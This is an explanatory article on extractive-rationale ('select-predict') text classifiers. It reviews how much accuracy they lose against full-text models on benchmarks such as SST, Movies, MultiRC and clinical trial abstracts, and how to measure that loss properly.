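# The accuracy cost of extractive explanations: classifiers that predict from highlighted text compared with full-text models

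## Classifiers that predict from selected words only

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to a category. For example, it might label a film review as positive or negative, or a clinical trial report as showing that the treatment helped or made no difference. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which turn the words into numbers and combine them in so many steps that nobody can see directly which words led to the answer.

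A select-predict classifier shows which words its prediction is based on by splitting the work between two components. The selector reads the whole text and picks out a few words. The predictor receives only those words and outputs the category. The selected words are called the highlight, and the user sees them as the explanation. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design for neural networks and gave medicine as an example of where it would be useful, because someone has to be able to check the basis for a prediction that affects the choice of treatment.

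A classifier that predicts from a tenth of a text tends to make more errors than a full-text model, which is a classifier of comparable architecture trained on the same data but given the whole text.

### One review, followed through

Lei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a beer review of about sixty words. The reviewer had expected something different and doubts that the beer is true to its style, but finds it delicious. The reviewer then describes its appearance in one sentence, praising the colour and finish and noting that there is little carbonation, and its smell in the next. The beer got five stars for look and four for smell. Suppose the task is to predict the stars for look.

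The selector goes over the text and attaches a 1 or a 0 to every word. In the illustration six words get a 1, "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and all the others get a 0. The highlight length, which is the share of the text's words that the selector may pass on, is then about 10%. The predictor receives the six words and outputs five stars. (A star rating is a number, and the predictor of Lei and colleagues does output a number between 0 and 1. Most later work puts a class in its place and leaves the rest of the design alone.)

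Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the whole procedure as one formula:

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

Here x is a text of n words, and m is the complete classifier. The selector m_s outputs m_s(x), a row of n digits, with a zero or one for each word. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each word is multiplied by its corresponding digit. The predictor m_p takes the result as input.

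A word can be multiplied by a digit because a neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Multiplying by 1 leaves the vector unchanged, while multiplying by 0 turns it into a row of zeros. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, implement the formula literally, so their predictor receives a text of the original length with blanks in it. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, instead train their predictor on a new dataset of only the extracted snippets.

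Terminology varies between papers. Lei and colleagues call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder. They call the highlight a "rationale", which is still the usual term. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against "rationale", partly because it has several other meanings in the field and partly because "rationalization" suggests a human intention behind the selection that the model need not have.

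### What the reader of a highlight knows

Someone who sees the six words about colour knows that the predictor received no others. In this literature, an explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the model used, and the accepted test for highlights is whether the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input. Jain and colleagues call this faithfulness "by construction" because the guarantee holds however complicated the predictor is. But the other words must be replaced with zeros before the predictor starts mixing information between neighbouring words, as Dai and Goebel do, and modern networks start this mixing at an early stage.

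This knowledge has practical uses. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a developer who wants to separate a classifier's mistakes into those where it used the wrong part of the text and those where it used the right part but drew the wrong conclusion. The two kinds of mistake need different fixes. They also describe a user who disputes a decision and can object either that the model ignored something or that the highlighted words do not support the outcome. In Dai and Goebel's medical example, a classifier trained on biased data might predict cancer from a radiology report because of the hospital's name. A radiologist would never have marked the name as evidence, but highlighting it is a good explanation because it shows what the model used and lets the reader see that the prediction may be unreliable.

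The guarantee is still narrow. Jain and colleagues state two limits of their method that apply to the design in general. First, the highlight does not show why the selector chose these words. In the beer review, the remark about carbonation also concerns the look of the beer, but the reader cannot tell why the selector left it out. Second, the highlight does not show how the predictor gets from the words to the class, because the predictor is a neural network as opaque as any other.

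Unselected words never reach the predictor, but they do reach the selector, so they can still change the prediction by changing which words are selected. If the beer review had opened with a scathing sentence, for example, the selector might have passed on the words about carbonation instead of those about colour, and the opening sentence would not appear in the explanation. In the worst case, the selector effectively decides the class itself and passes on words that encode it in a way the reader would not recognise. This failure needs separate checks.

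### Heatmaps computed after the prediction

The more common way to explain a classifier is to train it on the full text, take its prediction, and then, without changing the model, estimate how much each word mattered. Colouring the words by these scores gives a heatmap. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) sorts these methods by mechanism. Some use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. Others remove or alter parts of the input and measure how the output changes. LIME, one of the best-known tools, fits a simple, readable model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the text.

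A heatmap doesn't reduce accuracy, because it explains a full-text model's prediction without changing it. But it can't guarantee that the prediction depended only on the highlighted words, since the model used the whole text and the scores are only estimates of how much each word mattered. Dai and Goebel attribute the popularity of such tools (LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients) to convenience, and warn that the features they mark may not be the ones that mattered. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give highlights, are slightly more favorable to gradients because they have a clear meaning as local sensitivities, but also note that the results can be counterintuitive.

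Attention weights, which a network computes internally when it combines words, can mislead readers about which words mattered, as Jain and colleagues explain. By the time the network weighs the word at a given position, the vector at that position may contain information from any other word in the text. In the beer review, the vector at "color" may already include the remark about carbonation. Strong highlighting on "color" in the heatmap then reflects some unknown interaction among many words, so it does not measure the importance of "color" itself. A select-predict classifier avoids this problem by removing the unselected words before the predictor runs.

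### The original aim and its loss function

Lei and colleagues asked two things of a highlight. It should be short and coherent, a phrase or two that a person can take in, and it should be sufficient: the predictor should reach nearly the same output from the highlight as it would from the whole text. They had no examples of good highlights to train on and did not want to need any, so they wrote both wishes into the quantity that training minimises. For a text x with correct rating y, and a selection z of zeros and ones, the cost is

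cost(z, x, y) = ‖m_p(z ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of the prediction made from the selected words. The second adds a penalty of λ₁ for each selected word. The third adds λ₂ each time the selection switches on or off between adjacent words, so it penalises breaks in the selection.

For the six consecutive words about colour, ‖z‖ is 6 and there are two switches, one at each end. For six words scattered singly through the review, ‖z‖ would also be 6, but there would be twelve switches. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their experiments on single aspects of the beer, which makes the penalty 10λ₁ for the phrase and 30λ₁ for the scattered words. A word that extends an existing phrase therefore has to reduce the squared error by more than λ₁ to be worth including, and a word standing on its own by more than 5λ₁.

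The selector of Lei and colleagues assigns probabilities to selections, so training minimises the average loss over the selections it might draw. Later versions control length more directly. Jain and colleagues apply no penalty until the selected share of the text passes a chosen limit. Dai and Goebel penalise the squared difference between the number of selected words and a target number. With a target of 10%, a review of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) should yield a highlight of about 26 tokens.

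The stated aim was a prediction close to the one from the full text, but the first term of the training objective compares the prediction with the correct answer, and no other term involves a full-text model. Training can therefore produce a short, coherent highlight and a predictor that does as well as it can with that highlight, but is still much less accurate than a full-text model would have been. Measuring this gap requires training a full-text model and comparing the two.

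A select-predict classifier can be trained in two ways. In joint training, used by Lei and colleagues, the selector and predictor learn together from only the class labels (or ratings), which is difficult because each word must be either kept or dropped. In separate training, which Jain and colleagues proposed as FRESH, the selection is fixed first, for instance by keeping the words that an ordinary full-text model scores highest, and a new predictor is then trained on the selected text alone.

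### The datasets

Seven collections of English text recur in the measurements of what the design costs.

- **SST**, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank of Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, holds 11,855 single sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels on a five-step scale; a suffix, as in SST-2 or SST-5, gives the number of classes in use.
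- **IMDB**, which is Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all strongly positive or strongly negative.
- **Movies** is a smaller set of 2,000 film reviews, also positive or negative, with an average of 774 tokens and with the supporting passages marked by people.
- **BeerAdvocate** contains 1,586,259 beer reviews by the count of the Stanford repository SNAP, with a median of 126 words and separate ratings for appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression.
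- **AG News** consists of 127,600 news items of about 30 words each, to sort into science, sports, business and world.
- **MultiRC** pairs passages of about 300 words with questions whose answers depend on several sentences, and the classifier has to mark a proposed answer as true or false.
- **Evidence Inference** draws on reports of randomised controlled trials and asks whether a treatment significantly increased, significantly decreased or did not significantly change an outcome compared with an alternative.

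The beer reviews come from *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012), a study of which sentences in a review discuss which aspect. McAuley and colleagues labelled about a thousand reviews sentence by sentence, which let Lei and colleagues check whether a highlight for smell came from a sentence about smell. A beer that scores well on one aspect usually scores well on the others (the average correlation is 63.5%), so a classifier can predict the rating for look fairly well from praise of the taste. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues selected subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the correlation is weaker.

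Evidence Inference is the only medical dataset of the seven. Its full articles average 4,761 tokens in DeYoung and colleagues' version, but Jain and colleagues use only the abstracts, which average 349. The passages that people marked as evidence cover about 10% of an abstract, compared with 18% of a MultiRC passage and 31% of a Movies review. Jain and colleagues rounded these shares to the nearest 10% and used them as the highlight lengths for their classifiers. For SST and AG News, which had no such markings available, they used 20%.

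The restriction lowers scores by very different amounts across these datasets. On IMDB, Dai and Goebel report 91.4% accuracy for a full-text model and 91.2% for a select-predict classifier of the same type that predicts from a tenth of the review. On the trial abstracts, Jain and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.73 for the full text (macro F1 gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1). With a tenth of the abstract, their separately trained classifier reached 0.68, and the best jointly trained one reached 0.53.

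Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether an explanation justifies this kind of loss in accuracy. People can point to the words that support a decision without deciding any worse, and it is hard to say how many more errors a doctor or patient who needs life-saving advice should accept in exchange for an explanation. This raises the questions of how much accuracy a classifier loses when its predictor is given only part of the text, and when that loss is acceptable.

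## How to measure the accuracy loss

The accuracy loss is the score of a full-text model minus the score of a select-predict classifier. Anything unrelated to the highlight that changes either score distorts the loss, so most of the effort in measuring it goes into training two models that differ only in whether they predict from the full text or from the highlight.

### Training the two models

The first step is to train a full-text model, which should learn from the same texts as the select-predict classifier and use the same encoder, the network that turns words into vectors. Jain and colleagues used BERT, which is pretrained on general text, for SST and AG News. They used its variant RoBERTa for MultiRC and SciBERT, a variant trained on scientific text, for the trial abstracts. They also rebuilt the older jointly trained designs around these encoders, since a design from 2016 would otherwise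 have scored worse simply because its network was older.

The next step is to fix the highlight length. A classifier that may highlight the whole text need not lose any accuracy, so a loss figure means little without the highlight length. The length should come from the intended use, or from the training and validation texts (the latter are held back for choosing settings), but not from the test texts. This matters a good deal on Movies, where the passages that people marked cover 9% of an average training review and 7% of a validation review, but 31% of a test review, because DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete markings for testing. Jain and colleagues allowed 30% on Movies, which matches the test figure. The validation figure, rounded in the same way, would have given 10%. Brinner and Zarrieß had to change the measure they used to pick the best version of their model, because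 the marked passages are much shorter in the validation reviews than in the test reviews.

Both models then need several training runs, because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of some of the network's weights. A number called the seed determines these choices. Jain and colleagues used five seeds. When they trained the design of Lei and colleagues on SST and let it select scattered words, the mean macro F1 was 0.74, but single runs ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The full-text mean was 0.90, so a single run could have shown a loss as small as 6 points or as large as 43.

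The results should include the spread as well as the mean for both models. *Why do you think that?* (2020) reports a score of 53.3 ± 14.1 on Movies for a classifier that predicts from a single sentence and had no marked sentences to learn from. The large spread suggests that some runs did much better than others, which points to unstable training as well as a lack of information in one sentence. From the mean alone, a reader might conclude that every run did little better than guessing.

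### Three ways to state the loss

Let F be the full-text model's score, S the select-predict classifier's score and C the score expected from guessing, all between 0 and 1. Then:

accuracy loss = 100 × (F − S), in percentage points

relative error increase = 100 × (F − S) / (1 − F), in percent

share of the margin above chance lost = 100 × (F − S) / (F − C), in percent

Jacovi and Goldberg use the second form. On SST, Jain and colleagues report 0.90 for the full text and 0.81 for their best select-predict classifier, an accuracy loss of 9 points. The error goes from 0.10 to 0.19, an increase of 90%. Guessing between two classes scores about 0.50, so the full-text model is 0.40 above chance and the select-predict classifier loses 0.09 of that, or 23%. The table shows the same calculations for two more of their results.

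| Dataset | Full text (macro F1) | Select-predict (macro F1) | Accuracy loss | Relative error increase | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9 points | 90% | 23% |
| Movies | 0.95 | 0.87 | 8 points | 160% | 18% |
| MultiRC | 0.68 | 0.67 | 1 point | 3% | 6% |

The SST and MultiRC rows come from separate training. The Movies row shows the best result for the jointly trained design of Lei and colleagues; separate training reached 0.94 on Movies.

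Treating 1 minus F1 as the error is a convention. The F1 score of a class combines precision (the share of texts assigned to the class that belong there) with recall (the share of the class's texts that the classifier finds), so 1 minus F1 is not the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong. The two are usually close on SST and Movies, because the classes are equally common, but they can differ widely on other datasets. In the MultiRC test set, 57% of the proposed answers have one label and 43% have the other. A classifier that always outputs the more common label is wrong 43% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.36, so the convention gives an error of 0.64. Computing accuracy alongside macro F1 shows how many predictions are wrong.

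Movies loses fewer points than SST, yet its relative error increase is almost twice as large because the loss is divided by the full-text model's error. A full-text model at 0.95 has an error of 0.05, so each point lost adds 20% to it, while for a model at 0.68 each point adds about 3%. The upper limit also differs by dataset. If the MultiRC classifier fell to guessing, its relative error increase would be 56%, well below the actual 90% on SST, while the same fall on Movies would give 900%. Averages and rankings based on relative increases therefore mostly reflect how good the full-text models were.

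The relative figure is still useful to someone who has to deal with the consequences of each error, who may well want to know that 5 errors in a hundred have become 13. The share of the margin better measures how much of what the model could learn from the text remains after the restriction, but it becomes inflated when the full-text model is barely better than chance. With F at 0.55 and C at 0.50, a loss of one point is 20% of the margin.

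The three measures can give different answers about which of two classifiers loses more. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) compares two designs on SST, each with its own full-text model. HardKuma, a jointly trained design by Bastings, Aziz and Titov, scored 77.6 against 81.7 for the full text. The best version of FRESH, the separately trained design, scored 87.7 against 90.1. HardKuma loses more in points (4.1 against 2.4) and as a share of the margin above chance (13% against 6%), but FRESH has the larger relative increase in error (24% against 22%). Publishing F and S avoids this problem because readers can compute all three measures from them.

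### Rounding and the size of the test set

Papers in this field often report scores to two decimals, which is too coarse for calculating the relative increase in error when the full-text model is good. Separate training on Movies lowered the reported score from 0.95 to 0.94, which is a 20% increase in error if calculated from the rounded scores. Since 0.95 can stand for anything from 0.945 to 0.955, and 0.94 for anything from 0.935 to 0.945, the actual increase could be anywhere from zero to about 44%. It would be zero if both unrounded scores were 0.945, and 44% if they were 0.955 and 0.935, because the error would then rise from 0.045 to 0.065.

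Rounding also affects larger losses, though less. The 160% for the jointly trained classifier on Movies could be from 127% to 200%, and the 90% on SST could be from 76% to 105%. The MultiRC figure could be from 0% to about 6%. Reporting a third decimal or the number of errors would remove this uncertainty.

A small test set leaves the measured loss uncertain. DeYoung and colleagues list 200 test reviews for Movies, but Jain and colleagues count 199, as does Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "movie_rationales"*, which describes the released data. One percentage point is therefore about two reviews. Read as accuracies, 0.95 and 0.94 mean about 10 and 12 wrong reviews, and the 8-point loss means about 16 extra errors. One point is about 18 sentences on SST, which has 1,821 test sentences, and about 48 answers on MultiRC, which has 4,848 test answers.

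Another 199 reviews would have given somewhat different scores, and the standard error estimates how different. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) sets out two formulas for comparing models A and B on N test items:

SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

SE_paired = SD_d / √N

The unpaired formula treats the two scores as independent. For accuracies of 0.95 and 0.94 on 199 reviews, the standard errors are about 1.5 and 1.7 points, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference. The estimated loss is therefore 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.5 points (1.96 standard errors).

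The paired formula relies on both models having classified the same reviews. Each review gets a difference d, which is 1 if only the full-text model was right, −1 if only the select-predict classifier was right, and 0 otherwise. SD_d is the standard deviation of these differences. If the models tend to misclassify the same reviews, most differences will be 0, which makes the interval narrower. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired version whenever practical, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the gain in precision requires no extra work.

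Even so, pairing cannot rescue a one-point loss on Movies. In the most favourable case the two models disagree on just two reviews and the full-text model is right about both. The paired standard error is then 0.7 points and the interval is 1 point give or take 1.4, which still includes zero. The 8-point loss is safer: the unpaired interval, with a half-width of 5.6 points, already excludes zero. (These formulas need a score for each text, so they apply to accuracy. Macro F1 has no such scores.)

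MultiRC has far more test items, but many share a passage, so they are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered standard error for such cases, again computed from the differences.

Measured accuracy varies with the training seed and, separately, with the choice of test texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras ran each model five times and compared the runs with t-tests, which accounts for the randomness in training but not for the choice of test texts. A t-test on five runs can also miss a real loss, so "no significant difference" does not mean the loss is zero.

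### Comparisons that mislead

Some of the largest distortions come from comparing models with different encoders. In the SST experiment of Chrysostomou and Aletras, HardKuma and its full-text model used an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, while FRESH and its full-text model used BERT. Comparing HardKuma's 77.6 with BERT's 90.1 would give a loss of 12.5 points and a 126% increase in error. But 8.4 of those points are the difference between the two full-text models, neither of which uses highlights. Comparing FRESH's 87.7 with the LSTM's 81.7 would turn a loss of 2.4 points into a gain of 6.

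DeYoung and colleagues' tables make it easy to draw an even more misleading comparison of this kind, although they do not draw it themselves. The full trial reports in Evidence Inference were too long for them to run BERT on, so their full-text model used GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, and scored 0.429. One of their select-predict classifiers could use BERT because it reads the reports sentence by sentence. It also learned from passages that people had marked as evidence, and it scored 0.708. Comparing these scores directly would suggest that hiding most of the report improves the score by 28 points.

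*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) compares a new method of choosing highlights with a main baseline that has the same architecture and training algorithm and selects text in units of the same size. Any difference in results is therefore likely due to the method itself. A comparison with a full-text model needs to be matched just as carefully.

Comparing the losses of two select-predict classifiers also requires matching highlight lengths. On SST, HardKuma set its own highlight length and kept 56.8% of the average sentence, while FRESH was limited to 20%. HardKuma lost 4.1 points with much less selective highlights than FRESH, which lost 2.4.

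Unequal tuning is harder to see in a results table. Jain and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the two penalty weights in the design of Lei and colleagues and kept the one with the best validation score. They ran no such search for FRESH, which has no extra settings of this kind, or for HardKuma, whose settings they took from its developers' code. The design of Lei and colleagues still scored below FRESH on most datasets, so the extra tuning cannot explain FRESH's advantage. The lack of tuning may have lowered HardKuma's score, however. HardKuma reached at most 0.60 on SST in their experiment, compared with 0.776 in the experiment of Chrysostomou and Aletras, who did tune it. The encoders and highlight lengths also differed, so tuning may account for only part of the gap.

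Choosing the best method for each dataset from the test scores, as the table above does, understates the loss that a user who had to choose beforehand should expect. Jain and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the words for separate training. Scores based on attention gave their best result on SST (0.81), and scores based on gradients gave their best on MultiRC (0.67). Using attention on both datasets would raise the MultiRC loss from 1 point to 5, and using gradients on both would raise the SST loss from 9 points to 20. The scoring method should be chosen using the validation texts instead.

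Some classifiers are held to a length limit only at test time. Jain and colleagues found that both jointly trained designs tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so for testing they cut the selection to the required length before passing it to the predictor. A predictor trained on complete texts then has to work from a fifth of one. Some of its errors come from this unfamiliar kind of input, and a predictor trained on highlights of the right length might avoid them. The score of 0.87 on Movies comes from this procedure, so the loss of 8 points may overstate the loss due to the highlight itself.

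Finally, the "full-text" model may not have received the full text. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) truncates longer inputs, as is common. Doing this on Movies would remove about a third of an average review, possibly including the verdict. Losing evidence this way lowers the full-text model's score, which makes the accuracy loss from using only highlighted text look smaller than it is.

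This does not seem to have happened in Jain and colleagues' experiment, although their Movies reviews average 728 words. They describe encoding each review in pieces of 512 tokens and running an LSTM over the results, so the classifier processes the whole review. Brinner and Zarrieß instead train on one randomly chosen segment of a long review at a time and test on overlapping segments that cover the whole review. During training, however, each segment is given the complete review's label even if the segment contains no opinion.

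Researchers sometimes shorten very long documents before giving them to either model. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) uses BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles that average 3,300 tokens. It keeps only the stretch of each article whose words best match the question. If that stretch fills BERT's 512 tokens, it is about 15% of an average article, and a 20% highlight taken from it is about 3%. The measured loss then excludes any accuracy lost by shortening the article.

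## Losses reported on sentiment, topic and question-answering benchmarks

Most of the comparisons in this section date from 2019 to 2022 and use encoders from those years. The best select-predict classifier for a dataset typically scores 1 to 9 percentage points below the full-text model, while designs that trained badly lose 20 points or more. Dai and Goebel (2026) report a loss of only 0.2 points on IMDB with a tenth of the words, but IMDB reviews are long and strongly opinionated. The figures for topic classification, question answering and medical text all come from the older experiments.

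### Five datasets with matched encoders

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH, their separately trained design, with two jointly trained designs, HardKuma and one by Lei and colleagues. These three designs and the full-text model all used BERT or one of its variants, and the three designs had the same highlight length on any given dataset.

FRESH chooses its highlights using word scores from a full-text model. Jain and colleagues tried scoring each word by its gradient and by the attention weight between it and a special marker at the start of the text, whose vector the classifier uses for its output. The highlight is either the highest-scoring words, wherever they appear, or the unbroken stretch of text with the highest total score. The scores need not faithfully explain the full-text model, because FRESH guarantees only that the predictor receives nothing but the highlight.

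Each text in MultiRC and the trial abstracts comes with a query. The MultiRC query is the question and the proposed answer, 18 words on average, and the query for an abstract names the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. The predictor always receives the full query, and the highlight length limits only the passage or abstract. A model can therefore still use the query to guess the label, however short the highlight is.

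The table gives the mean macro F1 on the test texts, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets. For each design it shows the variant with the best test score.

| Dataset and highlight length | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 20% | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) |
| AG News, 20% | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.77 (0.18–0.78) |
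| Trial abstracts, 10% | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) |
| Movies, 30% | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | no result |
| MultiRC, 20% | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) |

FRESH lost 9 points on SST, 5 on the trial abstracts, 3 on AG News and 1 each on Movies and MultiRC. The design of Lei and colleagues lost 16 points on SST, 20 on the trial abstracts, 2 on AG News, 8 on Movies and 4 on MultiRC. Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH performs nearly as well as the full-text model. That is fair for Movies and MultiRC, but on SST the error almost doubled.

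The HardKuma column probably understates what that design can do, because Jain and colleagues cut its highlights to length only at test time and did not tune its settings. They also note that HardKuma replaces unselected words with zeros, which may disturb a pretrained encoder, especially when most of its layers cannot adapt. They updated only the top two layers of each encoder to save computing resources. The MultiRC score of 0.44 is lower than the 0.50 expected from guessing, so it reflects failed training and is almost no evidence of how much hiding four fifths of a passage lowers performance.

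Some of the printed ranges do not fit the means. If HardKuma had five runs on AG News and the worst scored 0.18, the mean could be at most about 0.66, but the reported mean is 0.77. The discrepancy is smaller for the medical dataset of trial abstracts. Five full-text runs ranging from 0.73 to 0.78 should average between 0.74 and 0.77, but the reported mean is 0.73. Rounding could barely explain this difference, so a misprint seems more likely. If the range is right and the mean is wrong, FRESH lost 6 to 9 points on this dataset instead of 5.

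### Sentiment

FRESH has its largest loss, 9 points, on SST, which also has the shortest texts. A sentence averages 17 words, so a 20% highlight contains three or four. In the 2022 comparison by Chrysostomou and Aletras, the best version of FRESH lost only 2.4 points on SST, also with BERT and a 20% highlight. One possible reason for the difference is that Jain and colleagues left most of the encoder as it was after pretraining. Another is the choice of word scores, which alone moved their SST result from 0.70 to 0.81. No experiment has separated these explanations, so the loss on short sentences with a 20% highlight could be anywhere from 2 to 9 points for the same basic design.

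HardKuma also did much better in its original experiments. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) wanted a selector that could be trained with ordinary gradient-based methods. This is difficult when the selector draws either 0 or 1 for each word, because the draw doesn't change smoothly with the selector's settings. They therefore take a continuous distribution between 0 and 1, stretch it slightly at both ends, for instance from −0.1 to 1.1, and round draws below 0 up to 0 and draws above 1 down to 1. Many draws are then exactly 0 or 1, but training can still adjust the distribution smoothly. If a word's value falls between 0 and 1, the predictor receives a scaled-down version of the word's vector. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a nonzero value as selected.

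On SST-5, the five-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, HardKuma with an LSTM encoder classified 45.84% of the test sentences correctly using about 40% of the words. The full-text model scored 47.4% (± 0.8), and the same study's version of the design of Lei and colleagues scored 42.22%. Guessing among five classes would be right about 20% of the time, so the losses of 1.6 and 5.2 points are 6% and 19% of the full-text model's margin above chance.

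Bastings and colleagues say that HardKuma reaches full-text performance with around 40% of the text. They base this on the validation sentences, where the full-text model scored 46.3%. On the test sentences, a small gap remains. A 40% highlight is also long, at about seven words of an average SST sentence, and both designs lost more accuracy with shorter highlights. When Bastings and colleagues examined highlights of about 24% of the text, they found that people had labelled most of the words HardKuma dropped as neutral, which suggests that it was removing the right kind of word.

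For the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues measured mean squared error on ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their full-text models had an error of 0.0088 or 0.0089, depending on the network. HardKuma had a larger error than the full-text models but a smaller one than the design of Lei and colleagues, and its advantage over that design shrank as the highlights got longer.

Its highlights also mostly matched the passages that people had marked as relevant. When it selected 13% of the words for look, 98.1% of them came from passages marked as being about look. When it selected 7%, the figures were 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. The design of Lei and colleagues reached only 80.5% for palate. A classifier can therefore select almost exclusively relevant words and still predict less accurately than one that reads the full text. Some of the difference may come from the correlation between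 aspect ratings, which a classifier cannot use when its highlight covers only one aspect.

Accuracy falls less when reviews are long. On Movies, the 30% highlight contains about 218 words, and FRESH lost one point. Jain and colleagues also tested people in the predictor's role, and the results help explain the small loss. They showed highlights from 100 test reviews to three crowdworkers each and took the majority answer. People identified the sentiment of 92% of the reviews from an unbroken FRESH highlight, 84% from a randomly placed stretch of the same length, and 99% from passages that other people had marked as evidence. A random third of a review is usually enough to identify its sentiment, so the predictor can stay accurate even if the selector is not very good.

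Dai and Goebel's loss of 0.2 points on IMDB is a relative error increase of about 2%, compared with the 13% to 22% that Jacovi and Goldberg listed for IMDB in 2020. The newer loss is smaller even though the model highlights only 10% of the text. However, the two papers used different models and training methods, so the difference is not a clean measure of progress.

### Topic

Topic classification is the only task where the older joint training of Lei and colleagues did about as well as FRESH. AG News items average 30 words, so the predictor receives about six. When the selected words could be scattered, joint training lost 2 points and FRESH lost 3. With 7,600 test items, these losses are too large to come from chance in the choice of items, but the one-point difference between the designs could come largely from rounding.

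A loss of 2 or 3 points increases errors by a third to a half, because the full-text model makes only about 6 errors per hundred items and the select-predict classifiers make 8 or 9. Someone who sorts a large volume of news would notice more items in the wrong section, even though a few names or technical terms are usually enough to tell sports from business.

Requiring an unbroken phrase lowered scores more here than on the other tasks, from 0.91 to 0.88 for FRESH and from 0.92 to 0.87 for Lei and colleagues' design. The words that identify a topic may be spread across the item, so six consecutive words include only some of them. On the trial abstracts, unbroken highlights scored higher than scattered words, with 0.68 against 0.66 for FRESH and 0.53 against 0.47 for Lei and colleagues' design. A trial's result often takes a whole clause to state, and picking out single words can break it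 up.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, people rated the readability of FRESH highlights from MultiRC at 3.68 out of 5 when the text was unbroken and 2.50 when the words were scattered. On topic classification, a developer may therefore have to choose between the more accurate highlight and the more readable one.

### Question answering and trial reports

FRESH lost only one point on MultiRC, but this is weak evidence that question answering loses little accuracy when the classifier uses only highlighted text. MultiRC answers depend on several sentences, yet the best FRESH result came from a single unbroken stretch of about 59 words, which would often miss evidence spread over the passage. The loss would probably have been larger if the full-text model had been combining such evidence.

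The study with crowdworkers supports this reading. Crowdworkers judged 87% of 100 proposed answers correctly when they saw passages that people had marked as evidence, 69% when they saw unbroken FRESH highlights, and 65% when they saw randomly placed stretches of the same length. The four-point difference between FRESH and random highlights is too small to show that FRESH selected better evidence than chance. The 18-point gap between marked evidence and FRESH highlights is well outside the sampling error.

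The full-text model scored 0.68 on MultiRC, about the same as people who saw a stretch of text that often lacked the evidence. It seems to have made little use of the rest of the passage, so hiding the rest lowered its score by only one point. A more capable full-text model might come closer to the 87% that people reached, and a select-predict classifier would then need a much better highlight to match it. The one-point loss applies to a RoBERTa model from 2020 and may not carry over to a more capable model.

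Longer documents are harder to test. DeYoung and colleagues found that no ready-made architecture suited all the datasets in ERASER, whose texts range from single sentences to the Wikipedia articles of BoolQ and complete trial reports. Their scores for the complete trial reports cannot be used to measure the accuracy loss, because the full-text model and the select-predict classifier used different encoders. Selecting text first did let them use a stronger encoder on documents that were too long for it to process whole.

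In a matched comparison on trial abstracts, FRESH lost 5 points while passing on about 35 words, roughly the length of the sentence that states the result. The loss corresponds to 36 of the 720 test items. If the two scores are treated as accuracies, the unpaired 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 5 points plus or minus 4.7, so the loss is probably real but could be quite small. Training adds to the uncertainty, because single FRESH runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. A single run could therefore have landed anywhere from 14 points below the full-text mean to level with it.

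Joint training did far worse than FRESH on the medical abstracts. With the same encoder and highlight length as FRESH, the design of Lei and colleagues lost 20 points and HardKuma lost 23. Guessing among three classes would score about 0.33, so these two designs lost half or more of the full-text model's advantage over guessing, while FRESH lost about an eighth. The training method made a difference of at least 15 points, three times what FRESH lost.

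An abstract is also an easier source than the complete report, because it condenses the trial to about 350 words and usually gives the main outcome explicitly. The losses on abstracts therefore do not show how much accuracy a classifier would lose if it had to find the same result in an article of several thousand words, perhaps in a table or a secondary analysis.

### Relative error increases on nine datasets

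Jacovi and Goldberg collected relative error increases for the same three designs on nine datasets to document that select-predict classifiers commonly perform worse than full-text models. They used published numbers where possible and ran the other experiments themselves. They warn in the caption that the architectures may differ across the table, so the figures do not show that any method is better than another.

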